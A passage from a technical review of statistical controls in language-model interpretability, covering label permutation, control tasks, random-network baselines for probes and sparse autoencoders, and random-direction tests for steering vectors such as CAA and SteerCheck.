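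Mölter and colleagues attribute the formula's excess to the fluorescent calcium indicator, which fades slowly and so makes successive measurements similar. The formula treats these measurements as independent, so it sets the edge too low. In simulations with ten true assemblies, Promax with the formula found more assemblies as the number of neurons grew, while the shifted version slightly undercounted in large arrays. On the zebrafish data, the count of 5 was also outside the expected range, but those 5 assemblies matched the average responses to the spots better than the 16 did.

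When samples are separate trials, the eigenvalues of shuffled data agree much better with the Marchenko–Pastur formula. *Relating the Structure of Noise Correlations in Macaque Primary Visual Cortex* reports that nearly all eigenvalues of the shuffled recordings fell within the Marchenko–Pastur bounds and the rest were extremely close to them.

There doesn't seem to be a published comparison on language-model activations, but consecutive tokens probably behave more like the zebrafish recording than like separate trials. In the earlier example with γ = 0.01 and a correlation of 0.9 between neighbouring tokens, shuffling each coordinate freely gives an edge of 1.21σ², the same wrong value as the formula for independent tokens. Circular shifts preserve this correlation and give the correct edge of about 1.77σ². Like free shuffling, they assume that the noise coordinates are independent of one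 another.

### Shuffling labels

For a probe, the researcher extracts the activations once, then shuffles the labels, retrains the probe and scores it on held-out examples. Repeating the shuffling, retraining and scoring B times gives the null scores used in the p-value formula from the first section. Shuffling the labels does not change the activations, so the null distribution reflects their unequal variances, dominant components and other features.

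In the idealised model, label shuffling gives the same answer as the formula. For the 1,024 film reviews, if the labels are irrelevant, the squared length of the averaged vector should be about 4 with a standard deviation of 0.09, in units where the true direction has length one. Shuffling the labels would produce these values without any estimate of σ². The real labels give about 5. On real activations the formula can be badly wrong, but shuffling remains valid if the labels are exchangeable, meaning that under the null hypothesis every rearrangement of them was as likely as the actual one.

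Repeated prompts break this condition. Suppose a researcher writes 100 prompts, gives each a random label, and generates ten paraphrases of each that keep its label and have almost identical activations. Because the labels are random, there is no real effect to detect. But if paraphrases of the same prompt appear in both the training and the test set, the probe can learn the prompt's label from the first group and predict it for the second, so its accuracy may approach 100%. Shuffling all 1,000 labels individually gives conflicting labels to paraphrases of the same prompt, so accuracy on the shuffled data stays near 50% and the permutation test returns the smallest possible p-value.

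Keeping all paraphrases of a prompt on the same side of the split prevents the probe from recalling test prompts from training, but it doesn't make the p-value correct. With 20 test prompts and ten paraphrases of each, chance accuracy has a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points, because there are only 20 independent cases. Shuffling the labels individually treats all 200 paraphrases as independent and gives a standard deviation of 3.5 points. A lucky score of 61% would then appear to be three standard deviations above chance.

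The solution is to shuffle labels between whole prompts, so that all paraphrases of a prompt share a label. *Refit the Probe* (2026) applies this idea to networks that track a changing state through a sequence, such as how deeply brackets are nested. Neighbouring states are related, so the control exchanges entire sequences of labels. On the bracket task, the control's accuracy stayed between 0.2415 and 0.2432, compared with 0.2423 for guessing from position alone, while the real probes reached 1.000. Ten shuffles can't give a p-value below 0.09, but the exact p-value hardly matters when the gap is this large.

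Topic and position cause a different problem, because they can predict the label without the feature. If most reviews of horror films are negative, a probe that detects horror will score higher on the real labels than on freely shuffled ones. Shuffling labels only within each genre preserves that genre's share of negative reviews, so a probe that detects only genre no longer beats the baseline.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses this method for probes that predict success from a model's internal state at some point in its reasoning. Since some positions have higher success rates than others, the control shuffles labels only among states at the same position. The real probes had a higher AUROC (the AUC of the previous section) than this control in all 50 cases, so they detected more than position. The average margin was 0.284 in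 a Llama model and 0.263 in a Qwen model.

Restricted shuffling reduces power because it leaves fewer rearrangements. With six prompts, three of them positive, there are only 20 ways to assign the labels. Swapping the names of the two classes doesn't change the accuracy of a retrained probe, so the lowest possible p-value is 2/20, or 0.10. Matched pairs, which are common in work on steering vectors, allow only a swap within each pair, but every additional pair doubles the number of rearrangements.

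At worst, shuffling labels within datasets changes nothing. This would happen with the reasoning-type data of Sahoo and colleagues, because each dataset contains only one type of reasoning. To use this baseline, a researcher would need several types of reasoning within one dataset.

### Control tasks

Researchers often mention control tasks together with label permutation, but the two methods test different things. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) tested whether a successful probe reflects the network's representation or has learned the task by itself. They trained probes on ELMo, an early language model, to assign each word one of 45 part-of-speech tags.

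For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag and used it wherever the word occurred. The word "dog" might always count as a verb. A probe can succeed only by identifying the word and memorising its tag. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task:

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
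| Linear, rank limited to 10 | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe was only 0.1 points better than the linear one on the real task but far better at memorising. Hewitt and Liang therefore recommend choosing probes with both high accuracy and high selectivity. On a second task, finding the word that each word grammatically depends on, one nonlinear probe scored 93.0% on the control and 92.3% on the real task.

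The random tags in the control task are predictable from the activations because the words recur in the test set with the same tags, so the control score of 71.2% does not show how a probe performs when there is nothing to find. If a researcher instead shuffled the tags of individual word occurrences, a probe could do little better on held-out data than always guessing the most common tag. Subtracting the control accuracy therefore does not give a p-value.

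Later work often blurs this distinction. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) shuffled the target values ten times and called the result a control task. A recent review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), describes control tasks as assigning random labels to inputs to break any genuine relationship between labels and activations, but doesn't mention that a word keeps the same label each time it occurs. The two procedures differ little if every input occurs only once, but when words recur, the difference can be tens of percentage points.

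Selectivity depends on the representation as well as the probe. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer than on its first (96.6% versus 97.2%) but more selective (31.4 versus 26.0). They suggest that word identity is harder to read from the second layer. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that control accuracy fell substantially when a random model replaced the trained one, and concluded that control accuracy doesn't measure the probe alone. Hewitt and Liang instead found higher control accuracy on an untrained network, perhaps because it still received ELMo's trained word vectors.

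The size of a difference is hard to judge without knowing how much the control varies. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) compares probe directions with two controls, random labels and random directions. The controls differed more in their spread than in their averages, so the paper divides each comparison by the spread of its control.

In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) make the more basic objection that maximising selectivity favours probes that are bad at memorising, although memorising words is part of knowing a language. It favours them because the best possible solution to a control task is a lookup table that returns each word's training label and guesses the most common tag for new words. They argue that researchers should use the most accurate probe available, because the aim is to estimate how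 much information the activations contain about the property, and a weak probe underestimates it.

Pimentel and colleagues keep the real labels instead of using random ones, and reduce the input to the identity of the word. The baseline is the information that the word alone provides, and the gain is what the activation adds. In 11 languages, they compared the language model BERT with fastText, which gives each word the same vector in every context. For part-of-speech tags, BERT's estimated gain was positive in only five languages and always below 9% of the total uncertainty about the tag. For grammatical dependencies, it was positive in all 11 but at most about 12%. The true gain cannot be negative, but some estimates for tags were, which shows how much error remains in the estimates.

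For the film reviews, the equivalent baseline is a probe that uses only the words of each review. If it predicts sentiment as well as a probe on the activations, the activation probe may detect only vocabulary, even if it easily outperforms a probe trained on shuffled labels.

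## Random-network controls and what training adds

The shuffles in the previous section cannot show that training created a feature, because they all use activations from the trained network. A random-network control tests the null hypothesis that the probe scores no higher on the trained network than on the same architecture with random weights. The researcher draws random weights, runs the same texts through the network, retrains the probe on the new activations and scores it on held-out texts. Repeating this with B sets of random weights gives the null scores for the usual p-value formula. The texts keep their real labels, so a probe on a random network can score far above chance.

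### What each version of the control keeps

A transformer starts with a table of token embeddings, followed by a stack of blocks that process them. Researchers can randomise some of these parts and keep others:

| Version of the network | What it keeps | What a higher score from the trained network suggests |
|---|---|---|
| All weights random | The architecture, and one fixed vector per token | Training helped |
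| All weights random, but with the mean and variance of each trained weight matrix | The same, plus the scale of the trained weights | Training helped by more than changing that scale |
| Blocks random, embeddings trained | Learned similarities between tokens | The blocks added something to the embeddings |
| One block random | Everything learned elsewhere | That block contributed |
| Early checkpoint | Whatever the network had learned by then | Later training helped |

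*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also recommends rotating the activations at random, which takes very little compute. However, this can't test a linear probe. If a rotation Q turns each activation x into Qx, a probe with weights Qw gives the same output as before, because (Qw)·(Qx) = w·x. The rotation also preserves the length of the weight vector, so the usual penalty on it stays the same. The retrained probe therefore scores the same after every rotation, and with B rotations the p-value is (1 + B)/(B + 1) = 1 whether or not there is a feature. Rotation also leaves the eigenvalues of the sample covariance matrix unchanged, so it can't test an outlier eigenvalue either.

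A rotation control is even less informative if the probe isn't retrained, because the old probe would drop to chance on rotated activations and any working probe would pass, including one on an untrained network. Rotations are useful only for claims that depend on the coordinates, such as the claim that a single neuron represents sentiment.

### Why untrained networks have features

Text has much structure before a network processes it, and random layers preserve some of it. *Nonlinear spiked covariance matrices and signal propagation in deep neural networks* (Wang, Wu and Fan, 2024) calculates how much they preserve when the inputs are Gaussian noise plus a few spikes. Each layer multiplies its input by a random matrix and applies a nonlinear function such as tanh to every coordinate. At the input, a spike produces an outlier if ℓ > √γ, as in the ordinary spiked model.

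The random layer then acts like a linear map plus fresh noise. If the function's output has mean 0 and variance 1 for standard Gaussian input, the linear part accounts for a share b² of that variance, where b is the function's average slope. For tanh, b² is about 0.93. Scale the input activations to length one, and let λ be the spike's eigenvalue in the n × n matrix of their inner products. The layer changes this to α = b²λ + 1 − b², and changes each bulk eigenvalue to a value t in the same way. The spike still produces an outlier after the layer if

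(n/width) × (average of t²/(α − t)² over the bulk) < 1

where the width is the number of neurons in the layer. This is the condition for unequal noise from the third section, with the width in the role of the sample size.

With 4,096 inputs in 4,096 dimensions and a spike of strength 3, the squared correlation between the inputs' positions along the top component and the true feature values is 0.67. It falls to 0.32 after one random tanh layer with 4,096 neurons, and a second such layer absorbs the spike into the bulk. Wider layers reduce the correlation less, so with 16,384 neurons per layer it is 0.56 after one layer and 0.45 after two.

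Wang and colleagues prove that this alignment never increases with depth in their random networks. In a transformer, alignment probably falls more slowly, because each block adds its output to its input and so keeps a copy of the embeddings. A probe trained on labels may also detect the feature after the outlier has disappeared.

Random layers can make a property linearly readable when it wasn't before. *Eigen-Spike Emergence and Quadratic Equivalents for Conjugate Kernels on Nonlinearly Separable Data* (Cranston, Kemp and colleagues, 2026) studies inputs in four clusters, one at each end of two perpendicular axes. Each input is labeled by the axis its cluster lies on. Both classes have an average of zero, so no linear probe on the inputs can separate them.

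They passed 5,000 such inputs in 15,000 dimensions through one random layer of 15,000 neurons with the ReLU function, which sets negative values to zero. At a spike strength of 18, about ten times the input threshold, there were two outliers, which distinguished the four clusters but were unrelated to the label. At a strength of about 610, two more outliers appeared, and one of them matched the label, so a linear classifier could use it. With tanh, no outlier matches the label in their model at any signal strength, because the label depends on a quadratic feature and tanh has no quadratic part.

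Some random layers produce outliers above the correct noise edge from pure noise, so such an outlier can come from the architecture alone. Cranston and colleagues show this with a cosine-shaped activation function, 6,000 samples, 1,000 dimensions and 1,000 neurons. Their theory predicts no such outliers for GELU, an activation function common in language models, once it is centred and scaled.

Training can change which outliers appear. The same researchers took the first-layer weights of a network after 50 training steps on two classes of photographs, when its test accuracy was 80.4%. They gave this layer the four-cluster data at a strength of 18, which had been too weak for the random ReLU layer to reveal the label. The trained layer produced four outliers, and the fourth eigenvector, which had looked like noise at the start of training, matched the label almost perfectly. Comparison with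 a random network would correctly show that this direction came from training, but the network had not been trained on the four-cluster data. Passing the control therefore doesn't show that a network learned the property in order to use it.

### Probes on BERT and Pythia

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies the control to three probing tasks, with 100 random networks for each.

For sentiment, the experimenters averaged BERT's token vectors over each of 1,000 film-review sentences from IMDb and trained a linear probe at every layer. They used ten-fold cross-validation, testing on each tenth of the data in turn after training on the rest. At every layer, as noted in the first section, the probes performed well above chance but not significantly better than probes on the fully reinitialised copies, although the advantage over those copies grew in the later layers.

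The part-of-speech test used 500 sentences of news text and one logistic probe per layer. Accuracy was highest in the middle layers, the only ones where it was significantly better than in the random networks. Even there, the probes beat the random networks by much less than they beat always guessing the most common tag.

The third task was to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names, using Pythia-160m. This time the control kept the trained embeddings and randomised only the blocks. A linear probe on the embeddings alone already explained about 45% of the variance in the coordinates (an R² of 0.45). Random blocks reduced the R² to about 0.38 by the last layer. The pretrained blocks did slightly better than the random ones, and by the final layers their advantage was about 25 standard deviations of the random scores. A small gain in R² can produce an advantage this large,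 because random networks that share the same embeddings may differ very little from one another.

The control kept the learned embeddings, so the comparison tested only what the trained blocks added. A fully random network would have no learned embeddings, so using it as the control would have attributed much more of the geographic information to training.

A layer may still contain the information even if a probe does no better on it than on a random network. In the paper's example, a probe can already read much of the information about part-of-speech tags from the token embeddings, and random layers preserve that information. The paper treats the gain over the random network as the quantity of interest, and suggests adding a task whose answer cannot be read linearly from the tokens.

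Failing the test is also weak evidence that training added nothing, because the test may lack power. With 1,000 sentences, the standard error of an accuracy is between one and two percentage points, so the sentiment test could easily have missed a small gain. A Bonferroni correction over BERT's 12 layers would need at least 239 random networks, so with 100 no layer could pass, however large its advantage.

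The trained network's advantage also depends on how much data the probe is trained on. In a random network, "superb" and "wonderful" have unrelated vectors, so a probe has to learn about each word separately. Trained embeddings may place them close together, which helps the probe with words it has rarely seen. The advantage could be largest with few labelled examples, or on test reviews whose key words are absent from the probe's training set. With thousands of labelled reviews, a probe on averaged random word vectors is a much stronger baseline.

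Trained networks can clearly beat the control, though. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) reports a probe accuracy of 94% on the activations of trained Pythia-1B, compared with 84% on an untrained copy. The tasks include identifying languages, professions, product categories and sentiment, with 4,000 training and 1,000 test examples per task. The ten-point gap is far larger than the sampling error. But 84% is also far above chance, so most of the probe's gain over guessing did not require a trained network.

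### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

Sparse autoencoder features have no ground-truth labels, so researchers often judge them by how easily they can be described. In automated interpretability scoring, a language model reads examples on which a feature is active and writes a description. A model then uses the description to judge new examples. In the version called fuzzing, it reads texts with certain tokens highlighted and judges whether those tokens activate the feature. The score is an AUROC, so 0.5 is chance.

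In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested whether automated interpretability scores depend on training. They trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, mostly using 100 million tokens. Each dictionary had 64 times as many features as the activations had dimensions, with 32 active at a time. For each autoencoder, Llama-3.1-70B described and scored 100 randomly chosen features.

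Three kinds of random network served as controls for the trained models: the model before its first training step, a model with all weights redrawn to match the mean and variance of each trained matrix, and one with redrawn blocks but trained embeddings. A fourth control kept the trained weights but gave every occurrence of a token a new random vector, which removes the link between the text and the activations.

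In Pythia-6.9B, the fuzzing curves of the trained and random networks overlapped, while the model with meaningless inputs scored near chance. The autoencoders' reconstruction metrics were also often similar for the trained and random networks. At the smallest model sizes, the random networks did worse than the trained ones, but the gap narrowed with size. The pattern held when Heap and colleagues trained some of the autoencoders on a billion tokens and when they changed the dictionary size and sparsity.

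Many features of the random networks just detect a token. One in layer 24 of a fully redrawn network responded only to the word "vegetables" and scored 0.96. The score can also be high when the description looks wrong. Another feature responded to the fragment "cou" in words such as "couple" and the French "Parcourez", but the language model described it as responding to polite expressions of gratitude, and the score was 0.946.

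Heap and colleagues did separate the trained and random networks with a simple additional measure, the entropy of each feature's activation over different tokens, which is low for a feature that responds to a single token. In the trained models, entropy rose in later layers, and some features had both high entropy and high interpretability scores. In the random networks, entropy stayed lower, and features that responded to many tokens were usually harder to describe. High entropy is not enough by itself, since the model with meaningless inputs had the highest entropy.

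Two mechanisms might explain why random networks give interpretable features. If an activation is a sum of a few directions from a large set, multiplying it by any matrix gives another sum of equally few directions, so random layers preserve sparse structure in the input. Random layers may also create sparse structure. When Heap and colleagues passed dense Gaussian vectors through a small random network, an autoencoder could describe the outputs almost as sparsely as the outputs from sparse inputs. Heap and colleagues did not determine which mechanism matters more in transformers.

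The study reports no p-value for any trained model. A test at the 5% level would require at least 19 autoencoders per layer, one for each random network. The study therefore shows that high average scores are possible without training, but not that every score from a trained model is within the random range.

Karvonen and colleagues ran a similar comparison with more varied measures. They trained autoencoders with about 16,000 features on layer 10 of Pythia-1B, before and after the model's training:

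| Measure | How it works | Better result |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | Predict a property from very few features | Trained, clearly |
| Spurious correlation removal | Remove features for gender, say, from a biased profession classifier and see if it improves | Trained, clearly |
| Reconstruction | Replace activations with the autoencoder's version and compare the model's predictions | Trained, clearly |
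| Automated interpretability | Predict from a description which texts activate a feature | Trained, slightly |
| Targeted probe perturbation | Remove one class's features and see if only that class's probe gets worse | Random |

On the supervised measures, the random model's features were about as good as, or worse than, individual activation coordinates. The small difference in automated interpretability broadly agrees with the fuzzing results, although Karvonen and colleagues used whole texts instead of highlighted tokens.

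They warn against drawing strong conclusions from the last row, because targeted probe perturbation measures changes in accuracy within one model, and the probes on the random model started from a lower accuracy. Single-word features might also improve the random model's score, since removing a word typical of one profession would have little effect on the probes for others. Whether an autoencoder passes a random-network control therefore depends heavily on the score used, and average interpretability is a poor choice for showing that training created the features.

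### When the threshold and the control disagree

A direction can pass the detection threshold but fail the random-network control. In the earlier example with 16,384 neurons per layer, the input spike remains an outlier after two random layers. If a trained network shows an equally strong outlier, the threshold correctly distinguishes it from noise, but the control shows that training isn't needed to explain it. The pure-noise example is a bigger problem for the threshold, because its outliers don't correspond to any feature of the input.

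The opposite can happen when training strengthens a feature that stays too weak for PCA to detect. In the example of 1,024 film reviews in 4,096 dimensions, the threshold is 2. If sentiment has strength 0.25 in random networks and 1 in the trained one, neither produces an outlier eigenvalue. With labels, however, the mean-difference direction would classify about 55% of new reviews correctly in a typical random network and 67% in the trained one. A thousand test reviews are enough to detect this difference, so the trained network would pass the control despite having no outlier.

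Exceeding a labelled detection limit doesn't guarantee passing the random-network control either, as BERT's sentiment probes show. Training may also make a feature harder for a probe to detect. If later layers replace information about individual words with information about meaning, a probe for one word could score lower on the trained network than on a random one. The control's p-value would then be near 1 even though the feature is plainly present.

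## Steering vectors and random-direction controls

Calling a direction a steering vector implies that pushing activations along it changes the model's behaviour in a particular way. This claim can fail because the estimated vector is mostly noise. It can also fail when the estimate is accurate, if other directions would have the same effect or if the model's output hardly depends on this one.

### Two ways to build a vector from pairs

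Most steering vectors come from contrast pairs, such as a truthful and a flattering answer to the same question. Subtracting one activation from the other cancels much of what the two answers share. Suppose that n pairs give the differences

yᵢ = δ + τzᵢ

where δ is the true difference and zᵢ is noise with variance 1 in every coordinate. The ratio ℓ = ‖δ‖²/τ² then has the role of the spike strength, and γ is again d/n.

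Contrastive Activation Addition (CAA), a widely used steering method, takes the mean of the differences. The mean's overlap with δ has the same form as for labelled activations:

‖δ‖² / (‖δ‖² + dτ²/n) = ℓ/(ℓ + γ)

The alternative is the top principal component, the leading eigenvector of the average of yᵢyᵢᵀ. Reversing the sign of a difference doesn't change yᵢyᵢᵀ, so this method ignores which member of each pair was positive. If the researcher doesn't subtract the mean first, the component therefore follows the formulas for unlabelled data, with a threshold at ℓ = √(d/n).

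With 128 pairs in 5,120 dimensions, the threshold is 6.3:

| Strength ℓ | Overlap of the mean | Overlap of the principal component |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.07 | 0 |
| 6.3 | 0.14 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| 20 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| 40 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| 360 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The mean is always at least as good as the principal component, but it is much better only when both are poor. At the threshold, 86% of the mean's squared length is noise, and reaching an overlap of 0.9 would take about 7,300 pairs. Unequal noise makes the principal component even worse, because a single noisy direction can replace δ as the top component. The mean's overlap depends only on the total noise variance.

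Ordinary PCA subtracts the average before finding directions, which in this case removes δ. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) considers pairs that all differ by the same vector. The mean recovers that vector exactly, but PCA can't, because it finds the direction in which the differences vary most and these differences don't vary. One option in the steering framework *EasySteer* (2025) avoids the problem by centring each pair on its own midpoint, which leaves yᵢ/2 and −yᵢ/2, so the average is already zero. Another option applies PCA directly to the differences, so the result depends on whether the PCA routine centres them. *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025) multiplies each difference by a random sign, which brings the average close to zero without changing yᵢyᵢᵀ.

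### Comparing two halves of the data

To estimate the overlap without knowing δ, a researcher can split the pairs into two halves and compute a mean vector from each. Each half has n/2 pairs, so its noise has a squared length of about 2dτ²/n. The noise in one half is independent of the noise in the other, and in high dimension the two are nearly perpendicular to each other and to δ. The inner product of the two vectors is therefore about ‖δ‖², and their cosine is about

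c = ‖δ‖² / (‖δ‖² + 2dτ²/n)

This is also the overlap of either half's vector with δ. The vector from all n pairs has less noise, and its overlap with δ is 2c/(1 + c). Psychologists call this correction the Spearman–Brown formula. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) uses it to measure how reproducibly irrelevant context changes a model's answers.

In the example with ℓ = 6.3, the expected cosine between halves is 0.07, which corresponds to an overlap of 0.14 for the full vector. The cosine between two random directions in 5,120 dimensions has mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√d = 0.014, so 0.07 is about five standard deviations above chance. Comparing the halves can therefore confirm a real difference even when the estimated vector is mostly noise.

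*On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) uses the same scale to judge cosines between steering vectors, counting anything beyond 0.05 as more than three standard deviations from zero. This calculation assumes that the noise has equal variance in all directions. If one component accounts for 10% of the noise variance, the standard deviation of the cosine between two pure-noise vectors rises to 0.10, and a cosine of 0.05 is only half a standard deviation from zero.

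Noise also limits the cosine between vectors for two behaviours. If each vector has an overlap of 0.14 with its true direction, the expected cosine between them is 0.14 even when the true directions are identical. *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026) therefore compares the cosine between its directions for missed cases and false alarms with a split-half cosine, using different patients in each half, as well as with 1.

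The choice of data split matters because anything common to both halves will look reliable. Kuli (2026), in *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels*, built emotion directions for the speech model Moshi from recordings of ten speakers. When each half of the split used five different speakers, the two anger directions had a cosine of 0.65, and anger and surprise had a cosine of 0.60. The two happiness directions had a cosine of 0.60, and happiness and surprise had a cosine of 0.59. These directions are reproducible, but they hardly distinguish one energetic emotion from another. Sadness was clearly separate. Different emotions looked more alike when all ten speakers were used for both directions, and Kuli attributes about a third of that similarity to the shared voices.

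Comparisons between steering vectors can easily use samples that are not independent. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) computed a reference vector from 500 pairs for each of 36 behaviours in Llama 2 7B Chat, then compared it with vectors from random subsets of 15 to 150 pairs. For most behaviours, the cosine exceeded 0.9 with 100 pairs and 0.95 with 150. Braun concludes that about 150 pairs are usually enough for a stable vector.

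However, the subsets came from the same 500 pairs as the reference, so the vectors share some of their noise. With no true difference, a subset of m pairs would have an expected cosine of √(m/500) with the reference, which is 0.45 for 100 pairs and 0.55 for 150. With a true difference, the squared cosine is about (ℓ + d/500)/(ℓ + d/m). Llama 2 7B has 4,096 dimensions, so a cosine of 0.9 at 100 pairs implies that ℓ is about 130. A reference from 500 fresh pairs would have lowered that cosine to about 0.85, and the cosine of 0.95 at 150 pairs to about 0.91. Braun's conclusion still holds for these behaviours, but the inflation is much larger for behaviours with a small true difference, where a reliability check matters most.

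### SteerCheck

A reproducible steering vector may still work no better than any other vector of the same size, so the usual control is to steer with random directions. *STEERCHECK* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) sets out a strict version of this test and applies it to a CAA vector meant to reduce sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. Steering Qwen3-14B with this vector at layer 28 shifted the model's preference towards the truthful answer by an average of 4.23 logits across 128 test items (a logit is a score that the model converts into a probability).

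Vectors of equal length can disrupt a model by very different amounts. Luo and colleagues therefore scaled each direction so that it changed the model's predictions on unrelated prompts by about the same amount, a KL divergence between 0.09 and 0.11. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The researchers did not use the sycophancy scores to choose the scaling.

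They compared the vector with 320 directions from each of three families:

- Isotropic directions are equally likely to point anywhere.
- PCA directions are random combinations of the top eight principal components of the activations.
- Sign-flipped directions come from the original pairs, with a coin toss for each pair deciding whether to reverse its difference before averaging. This is label permutation within pairs.

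| Null family | 95th percentile of the shift | Directions above 4.23 | Adjusted p | Spread (SD) of cosines with the CAA vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isotropic | 2.35 | 0 | 0.009 | 0.014 |
| PCA | 3.84 | 0 | 0.009 | 0.34 |
| Sign-flipped | 4.12 | 4 | 0.016 | 0.58 |

The p-values include a Holm correction, which is less conservative than Bonferroni. Luo and colleagues had set the threshold at 0.01 in advance, so the average shift was significant against the isotropic and PCA families but not against the sign-flipped one. It would have been significant against all three at 0.05.

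SteerCheck also requires the vector to do well on the items where it works worst. The test statistic is the seventh-smallest of the 128 shifts. It was −1.50, so steering moved the model at least that far in the wrong direction on at least seven items. The vector failed this part against every family, with adjusted p-values between 0.79 and 0.97, and therefore failed the complete test. Luo and colleagues caution that they never measured the power of the worst-item test, so failing it is not evidence that the vector has no specific effect. Reversing the vector shifted the score by −3.90, which is hard to explain as general disruption.

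To check that a vector could pass the complete test, the study also included one for continuing English text in French. It passed in both Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, with 999 directions per family and 512 test items. A vector for reducing toxic language passed only in DeepSeek. None of these three passes held in a sensitivity analysis that allowed the signs to depart slightly from fair coin tosses.

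### Why sign-flipped vectors resemble the original

The isotropic directions' cosines with the CAA vector have a spread of 0.014, or 1/√d, as expected for random directions. If the CAA vector outperforms them, this shows only that it works better than directions almost perpendicular to it.

Sign-flipped directions behave differently. Let u be the CAA direction, scaled to length one. After the coin tosses, the component of the average along u has mean zero and a standard deviation equal to the root mean square of yᵢ·u, divided by √n. The average's total length is about the root mean square of ‖yᵢ‖, also divided by √n. The two factors of √n cancel, so the cosine has a standard deviation of about

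A = rms(yᵢ·u) / rms(‖yᵢ‖)

For the sycophancy vector, A is 0.61 and the measured spread is 0.58. Collecting more pairs doesn't reduce the spread. Luo and colleagues simulated sign flips for 21 combinations of model, behaviour and layer, all from two related Qwen series, and found spreads from 0.44 to 0.92.

In the constant-difference model, the random sign flips reduce δ to about 1/√n of its size. Averaging also shrinks the noise, so the remaining δ can still be a large part of the resulting short vector. Matching the disruption then scales this vector back up. The null sample of sign-flipped directions contained near copies of the CAA vector. A quarter of the directions had a cosine above 0.5 with it, and all four that outperformed it had cosines between 0.80 and 0.93.

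The false-alarm rate is still correct if the two members of each pair are exchangeable, but the test loses power. Luo and colleagues measured the loss by planting directions with a known cosine to the behaviour gradient, the direction that raises the truthfulness score fastest. A cosine of 0.07 was enough to beat all 320 isotropic directions. A cosine of 0.20 was enough to reliably exceed the 95th percentile of all three families, but 0.15 was not. The CAA vector's cosine with the gradient was 0.154.

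Exchangeability is also doubtful here, because the truthful answer in every pair began with "No" and the sycophantic one with "Yes". A vector that only promotes the word "No" would be consistent across pairs, and random sign flips would destroy that consistency along with any effect of truthfulness. Passing the sign-flip test would therefore not have distinguished an effect of truthfulness from the promotion of "No".

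Sign flipping fails completely for steering vectors from uncentred PCA. The flips leave every yᵢyᵢᵀ unchanged, so each null vector is either the original or its exact opposite. About half of them therefore tie with the observed effect, and p is about 0.5 however well the vector works.

The three families together show how the effect depends on direction:

| Average cosine with the CAA vector | Share of the CAA vector's effect |
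|---|---|
| −0.88 | −80% |
| 0.00 | 29% |
| 0.30 | 73% |
| 0.49 | 85% |
| 0.90 | 97% |

More than a quarter of the effect does not depend on the direction. A direction with a cosine of 0.30 (an overlap of only 0.09) achieves almost three quarters of the effect. A poorly estimated vector may therefore steer nearly as well as an accurate one, so successful steering is weak evidence that the vector is close to δ. These results come from one behaviour at one layer, and the other components of the directions with intermediate cosines are not random and may contribute to the effect.

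### A broader study with twenty directions per control

Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, evaluates CAA more favourably. The study covers seven behaviours in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Raj chose the layer and strength of each intervention using validation data, then tested 109 distinct interventions on new questions. On average, steering raised the probability of the intended answer by 12.4 percentage points. Raj compared each intervention with 20 directions of the same length, 20 sign-flipped directions and 20 random directions with matched disruption. The average effect of every control was below half a percentage point.

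That average is not very informative for sign-flipped directions, because they are as likely to point against the CAA vector as along it, so strong effects in both directions cancel. Raj also reports how often CAA exceeded the 97.5th percentile of its controls. Across the four models combined, the rate was 96% for directions of the same length, 84% for matched disruption and 72.5% for sign flips. In Llama 3.1, the rate for sign flips was only 53%.

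Sign flips are thus the hardest control in both studies, as the cosine formula predicts. About 4.7% of SteerCheck's sign-flipped directions had a cosine of at least 0.9 with the original. If Raj's sign-flipped directions were similar, a set of 20 would contain at least one near copy 62% of the time.

With only 20 random directions, the 97.5th percentile lies between the two largest null values, so a vector no better than a random one would exceed it between 5% and 10% of the time, instead of 2.5%. Raj therefore treats the percentages as descriptive. They are still far above 10%, which is good evidence that CAA vectors usually have a larger effect than random ones. However, the 109 interventions are not independent, because many reuse the same vector at another strength.

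The two studies reached different conclusions mainly because they used different criteria. Raj averaged effects across many interventions, while SteerCheck required one vector to pass at the 1% level against every family and on its worst items.

### Detectable directions that steer poorly

The detection threshold and the split-half cosine depend only on activations, so a direction can pass both tests and still not produce the intended behaviour.

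For example, comparing Kuli's emotion directions with random ones showed that the anger vector had an unusual effect, but not that it produced anger. A probe could tell anger, happiness and surprise apart with 68% accuracy at layer 24, compared with 33% for guessing. Steering with the emotion directions also had a much larger effect than steering with four random directions, which left the model's tone almost unchanged. But when Kuli steered towards anger, an emotion classifier gave the resulting speech an average probability of 0.18 for anger and 0.33 for happiness. Of the four emotions, only sadness scored as high as real recordings.

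SteerCheck's sycophancy vector had a similar problem. Luo and colleagues tested it in two models, with two scoring methods each, on questions where the user was either wrong or right. The vector raised the truthful answer's score in all four tests when the user was wrong, but lowered it in three of them when the user was right. This suggests that the vector made the models contradict the user.

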